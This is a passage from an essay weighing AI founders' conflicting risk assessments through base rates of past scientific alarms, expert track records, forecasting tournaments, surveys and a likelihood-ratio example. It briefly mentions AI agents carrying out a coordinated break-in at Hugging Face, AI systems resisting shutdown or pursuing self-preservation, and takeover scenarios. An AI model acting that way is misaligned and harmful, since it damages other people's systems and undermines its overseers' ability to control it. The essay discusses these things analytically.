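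Their figures are consistent with almost any answer to that question. Four mistaken alarms out of 88 is about 5%. If all the unsettled and unregulated alarms were mistaken too, the total would be 47, or 53%. The 88 also aren't a sample of warnings in general, because they came from writers who were looking for false alarms. Those writers also missed some, such as the rules on routine recombinant DNA experiments, which would probably meet both conditions.

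The sociologist Allan Mazur used a less partisan list of 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971, compiled by an earlier researcher. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were right more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be right. This is mildly encouraging for founders, who usually work at such institutions, but Mazur was judging research reports, not open letters. The verdicts are also debatable. The review treats the 1959 cranberry scare as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled.

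### Do founders err more by alarm or by dismissal?

Later evidence has more or less settled twelve of the statements by eminent scientists in the historical cases. Five were dismissals of a risk, if James Watson's opposition to the recombinant DNA rules counts as one. Kehoe, James Lovelock and the Marshall Institute's physicists were wrong. Watson was roughly right, and so was Ernest Rutherford, within the limits he stated. The other seven statements were alarms. Leo Szilard, Clair Patterson, Molina and Rowland, James Hansen and the embryo-editing group of 2015 were right, while Berg's group and Bill Joy were mostly wrong.

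Three of five dismissals failed, against two of seven alarms, but a difference this size could easily be chance. If the five "dismissal" labels were assigned at random among the same twelve statements, at least three would fall on failed statements in 246 of the 792 possible arrangements, or 31%.

Small changes in the counting change the result a lot. Most readers in 1933 saw Rutherford's remark without its qualifications, and counting that version as wrong lowers the figure to 12%. Leaving out Joy and the Marshall physicists, who hadn't founded the fields they were discussing, raises it to 33%. The calculation also doesn't adjust for mistaken dismissals being easier to expose than mistaken alarms.

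The mistakes differ more in size than in number. Kehoe's error lasted for decades and affected a whole population, whereas Berg's delayed biologists by some months and gave them a few years of paperwork. Hansen and Tickner's own cases only partly support their suggestion that governments can catch needless regulation quickly. The swine flu programme ended within a year, but American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983.

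### What sets AI apart

Founders of other fields have also disagreed about risk, but they were seldom as evenly divided or as public about it as the founders of AI. Lovelock was soon almost alone in his view among the scientists who had discovered the CFC problem, and Teller and Oppenheimer argued largely in secret. Politicians on either side of the AI debate can easily find a famous researcher who publicly supports their position.

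Private companies also control the work to a degree that only the lead industry matched. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 90% of the notable models of 2025 to industry. Developers of several of the largest systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose their training code or the size of their datasets. Hinton and Bengio therefore can't stop the work as Berg could, or examine it as freely as Patterson could examine the air.

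AI also involves far more money than nanotechnology did. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Quartz puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. That is about 300 times the 2004 federal nanotechnology budget, which was enough to make a trade association lobby against a study. Signé cites an argument that large technology companies now influence every part of Kingdon's process by choosing which problems get attention, offering their products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research.

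But the AI industry isn't united against restraint. 董 reported that the heads of the top AI companies called for slower development and government oversight in September 2026. The lead industry never made such a call. The nearest precedent is DuPont, which accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, when it expected regulation anyway. It is still unclear whether the AI companies would support a binding rule that cost them money.

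The harm some founders fear would also be permanent. Chivers reported that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Among the historical cases, only runaway nanotechnology and mirror bacteria involved a comparable claim, and nobody had built either. The successful policies depended on correcting mistakes. Biologists relaxed their rules as the evidence improved, and governments tightened the ozone treaty when the damage proved worse than they had expected. If Christiano is right, a government could later loosen an AI rule that was too strict but might get no chance to repair one that was too weak. That is a strong argument for caution if the danger is real, but the founders disagree about whether it is.

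## How much weight a senior AI researcher's risk assessment deserves

Most people can't check the research on AI risk for themselves, so when its founders disagree they have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in this position:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
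- their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the most useful evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Ordinary people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but on the day they can see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so people have to judge the founders by their other forecasts.

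### Credentials, arguments and allies

Credentials don't help much in judging a senior AI researcher's risk assessment. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but the committees gave these awards for work on neural networks, not for views about the future. Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow had excellent credentials in physics when they wrongly blamed the Sun for global warming.

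Goldman describes two ways a novice can use the experts' arguments. Sometimes the novice can follow the reasoning and accept the conclusion directly. More often the reasoning depends on claims only a specialist can assess, such as whether an AI trained to pursue goals will resist being switched off. In that case, the novice can watch the experts debate and notice which of them answer objections, though Goldman warns that a polished debater can look better informed than they are.

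Neither side clearly wins on this test. LeCun's comparison with aviation doesn't address Hinton's point that a takeover would allow no second attempt. Hinton and Bengio haven't set out measurable steps by which a misbehaving model would cause everyone's death. When Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the audience's vote moved by only a few percentage points.

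Counting how many people agree with an expert can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, however many of them there are, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. An ally's agreement counts as extra evidence only if the ally would have been less likely to agree had the guru been mistaken. David Coady's *When experts disagree* replies that this principle isn't true in general. It could fail, for example, if well-informed people choose their guru carefully, since their choice is then some evidence that he is reliable.

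LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and now contradicts him in public, so Hinton's former colleagues are not simply his disciples. It is harder to tell how independent Hinton's and Bengio's views are. They worked on the same ideas for decades, and both changed their minds about the danger within a few months of ChatGPT's release. But Goldman would still give Bengio's opinion some separate weight if Bengio had examined Hinton's reasons critically before agreeing.

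### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. The New Republic quotes him adding that it might take ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade since, that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and that employers needed 130 days on average to fill a post.

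The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton predicted that AI would take over the reading of scans. This was within his expertise, and he was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

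Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists required knowledge of hospitals that he didn't have. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. Public insurance programmes in the United States pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI also made scans cheaper and faster, so doctors ordered more of them, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

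Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account somewhat understates the error, since his advice to stop training radiologists was plainly about the whole job. The direction is also still in dispute. The head of New York City's public hospitals says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects that claim.

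The forecast also did some harm. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the United States is now short of radiologists.

This failure is good evidence against Hinton's forecasts about jobs and dates, but weaker evidence against his estimate of the risk of extinction. Payment rules, legal liability and patients' needs protected radiologists, but an AI wouldn't need an insurer's approval to break into computers. Still, Hinton predicted what would happen to the world from what a machine could do, and paid too little attention to the institutions in between. Arguments that a superintelligent machine would take over can have the same flaw.

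### LeCun's and Bengio's records

LeCun has made mistakes in the other direction. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that the object moves too. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were doomed because they write one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying right, and a 10,000-word answer has less than one chance in 10,000.

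The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. Models now routinely check and revise their own work, and OpenAI's agents carried out a long, coordinated break-in at Hugging Face. LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models of this kind. That forecast runs until 2028 and looks poor so far.

LeCun has repeatedly underestimated what language models can learn. These mistakes are more relevant to his view of the risk than the radiology forecast is to Hinton's, because one of LeCun's main reasons for calm is that language models understand too little to be dangerous. But the mistakes hardly affect his separate argument that engineers will have time to find and fix faults.

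Both men have had important successes. LeCun said in 2016 that machines would do most of their learning without human-labelled examples, and developers now do most of the training of language models this way. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, credits Hinton's approach with showing that a network could learn language without built-in rules of grammar, though he wonders whether Hinton foresaw how powerful it would be. These successes are a reason to trust both men about what neural networks can learn, but a much weaker reason to trust them about whether people will be able to control those networks.

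Bengio has made fewer forecasts that can be checked. He was on stage with Hinton in 2016 and, as Gans recalls, nobody there objected to Hinton's remark about radiologists, but that doesn't mean Bengio made the same forecast. In 2023 Bengio said he expected human-level AI within about five to twenty years, having previously expected it to take decades. That range extends to 2043, so it will be hard to count the forecast against him for a long time. His record therefore gives a novice little reason to trust or distrust him.

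### "Enough predictions"

In September 2026 Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's record on a *New York Times* podcast. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies rely on. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said, as Constantin reports. He also called the estimate of a 10% risk unscientific, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

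Huang was wrong about "all". In December 2025, Hinton predicted that AI would improve further in 2026 and become able to replace many more jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). The first part was clearly right. The second is hard to score because, as radiology showed, employers don't necessarily replace people when a machine can do one of their tasks.

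Huang's objection to the 10% figure was better founded, but Hinton had already said much the same. Hinton originally declined to give a number for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, saying only that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). He later put the chance of AI taking over at 10 to 20% but called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and described such numbers as "gut feelings".

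Takeover, catastrophic harm and extinction are also different events. AI could take over without killing everyone, or do catastrophic harm without taking over. News reports often blur them. Scribner gives Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance that society collapses, while Constantin gives the same range as the chance that humanity ends. Experts' estimates are comparable only if they are for the same event over the same period.

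Hinton replied to Huang in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he told the *Guardian*, "you wouldn't get on the bus." This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger must be likely before it matters, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint about where the 10% comes from. Safety officials can estimate how often buses crash from past crashes, but there is no such record for superintelligent machines. A passenger can also take the next bus, whereas stopping AI would mean giving up its benefits for as long as the halt lasted.

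Huang's own estimate has no better basis. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of something without the world ending. His estimate also runs only to 2030, while Hinton is talking about the coming decades. But a probability of exactly zero is a stronger claim than 10%, since no evidence could raise it. Severin Field, who ran the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes LeCun's estimate as also effectively zero.

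### Do famous people forecast well?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts whom the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. The media prefer confident people with one big idea, and such people forecast less accurately. The founders of AI became famous mainly for their discoveries, so the finding may apply less to them. If it does apply, it counts against LeCun's forecasts as much as Hinton's.

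A tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022 compared expertise with forecasting skill more directly. Its 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to figures quoted by the Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

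The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of those questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall. But language models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had expected, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On average, the specialists had given the AI advances that occurred a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

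This is a reason to give AI specialists more credit on AI, but it doesn't show that their 3% is a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Someone who correctly predicts that machines will improve quickly can still be wrong about what the machines will do. But the superforecasters' figure looks less reassuring if it depended partly on expecting slow progress.

A later project asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned participants, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These were careful people, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150, which suggests that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk.

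### What AI researchers say in surveys

A survey can include researchers who never sign letters or appear on podcasts. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, then the largest of its kind, and 2,778 did. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Some questions asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey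 never said how extinction would come about. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of campaigns about AI's existential risk.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider the risk a concern, and that she had written at length about the arguments against extinction. That is a fair defence of asking the question, but the answers depended on its wording. When the survey asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, higher than for the general question. An outcome can't be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes together, so many respondents were evidently not calculating anything, as Dietterich suspected.

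Field's smaller survey found a weak relationship between familiarity with safety research and concern about risk. The experts least familiar with the research worried least, and some people take this to mean that sceptics haven't read it. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowing it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

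The gap was wider on whether we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the survey's results. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. About one respondent in eleven worked on AI safety, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that also supported the study. Safety researchers know their own vocabulary, and many chose the field because they were already worried. The survey also tested familiarity with terms, not understanding of arguments. A critic could have rejected the idea behind instrumental convergence for good reasons without knowing the term.

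The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts. If the sceptics' views should get less weight because they know less about safety research, the views of the most concerned should get slightly less weight too. Neither correlation helps much in judging the views of Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, who have each heard the other side's case many times.

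### Who gains from being believed

Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs to show how much financial interests can matter. In that review, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may all have been sincere, since interests can influence which questions people ask and which results they find convincing.

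LeCun gains if governments leave developers alone. He also gains if investors believe that language models have reached their limits, because his own company is betting on a different kind of AI. Huang has more at stake, because slower AI development would mean fewer orders for chips. Yet he accuses people who warn of disaster of having "ulterior reasons", according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). Scribner notes that Huang has also suggested that some of the talk is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms.

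The worried founders have interests too. In 2025 Bengio started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors that included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Its case for funding is stronger if the danger is real. But Bengio also co-founded an AI start-up in 2016, which gave him a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, which builds language models and is unlikely to benefit from fear of them. But his warnings have kept him in the news at an age when most scientists have retired, and anyone would find it embarrassing to withdraw such famous warnings.

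TechSpot reports that leaving Google freed Hinton to talk about the dangers of AI without affecting his employer. But giving up a job is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right, and by late 2026 his inside knowledge of the company was more than three years old.

Warnings from company heads about their own products are the hardest to interpret. In November 2026 Kennedy remarked that Anthropic's new shareholders couldn't claim they hadn't been warned, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks openly about AI-made bioweapons and human extinction. Hinton was pleased that the company was speaking up. The warnings could be honest statements against the company's own interest, but they could also advertise how powerful its models are or protect it from investors' lawsuits later. An outsider can't tell which motive matters most, so these warnings deserve less weight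 than they would if the company had nothing to gain.

When someone has a motive to make a claim, their claim is weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. If Huang would call AI safe whether or not it is, his saying so gives no reason to think AI is dangerous.

### A worked example

These considerations can be combined in a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if the risk is serious than if it isn't. If a researcher is twice as likely to raise an alarm when the risk is serious as when it isn't, the alarm has a ratio of 2. A statement that someone would make either way has a ratio close to 1 and gives people little reason to change their minds. Robert Kehoe's statements about leaded gasoline were probably of this kind.

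The numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose you start with a 5% probability that the risk is serious, and then a founder raises an alarm with a ratio of 2:

1. Turn the probability into odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which gives 2 to 19.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 2 ÷ (2 + 19) is about 9.5%.

You multiply by the ratio for each additional founder who reached their opinion independently, but only once if three founders are repeating one person's judgment. A dismissal here has a ratio of 0.5, so it cancels one alarm, which has a ratio of 2.

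| Statements heard | Combined ratio | Probability that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| One alarm | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three independent alarms | 8 | 30% |
| Three alarms from one source | 2 | 9.5% |
| Three independent alarms and one dismissal | 4 | 17% |
| Three alarms from one source and one dismissal | 1 | 5% |

The same four statements can therefore lead to a probability of 17% or 5%, depending only on whether the alarms were independent. Real cases usually fall in between. The last column gives the probability that the risk is serious, not the probability that AI will kill everyone.

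Who chooses to speak also matters. Imagine 100 researchers, each with a 20% chance of being alarmed if the risk is serious and a 10% chance if it isn't. If you pick one at random and that person is alarmed, the odds that the risk is serious double. But if only alarmed researchers give interviews, you would almost certainly find three of them whether or not the risk was serious. Three interviews would therefore leave your estimate at about 5%, even if all three researchers had reached their views independently. The opposite bias is also possible. If employers discourage alarmed staff from speaking, a lack of public warnings is less reassuring than it seems.

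The three laureates largely avoid this problem because the Turing Award committee chose them years before their public split over extinction, and all three have since stated their views publicly. With the same invented ratios, two independent alarms and one dismissal double the odds, raising the estimate from 5% to 9.5%. If Hinton and Bengio count as a single voice, LeCun's dismissal offsets their alarm and the estimate returns to 5%. If LeCun would dismiss the risk whether or not it was real, his ratio is 1, and the estimate rises to between 9.5% and 17%, depending on how independent Hinton and Bengio are of each other.

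All this applies to people who know only what the founders concluded. Someone who has examined the evidence behind a founder's warning should give the founder's opinion less weight, since much of its value came from that same evidence. For example, officials who have read a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack have less need to ask what Hinton or LeCun thinks of it.
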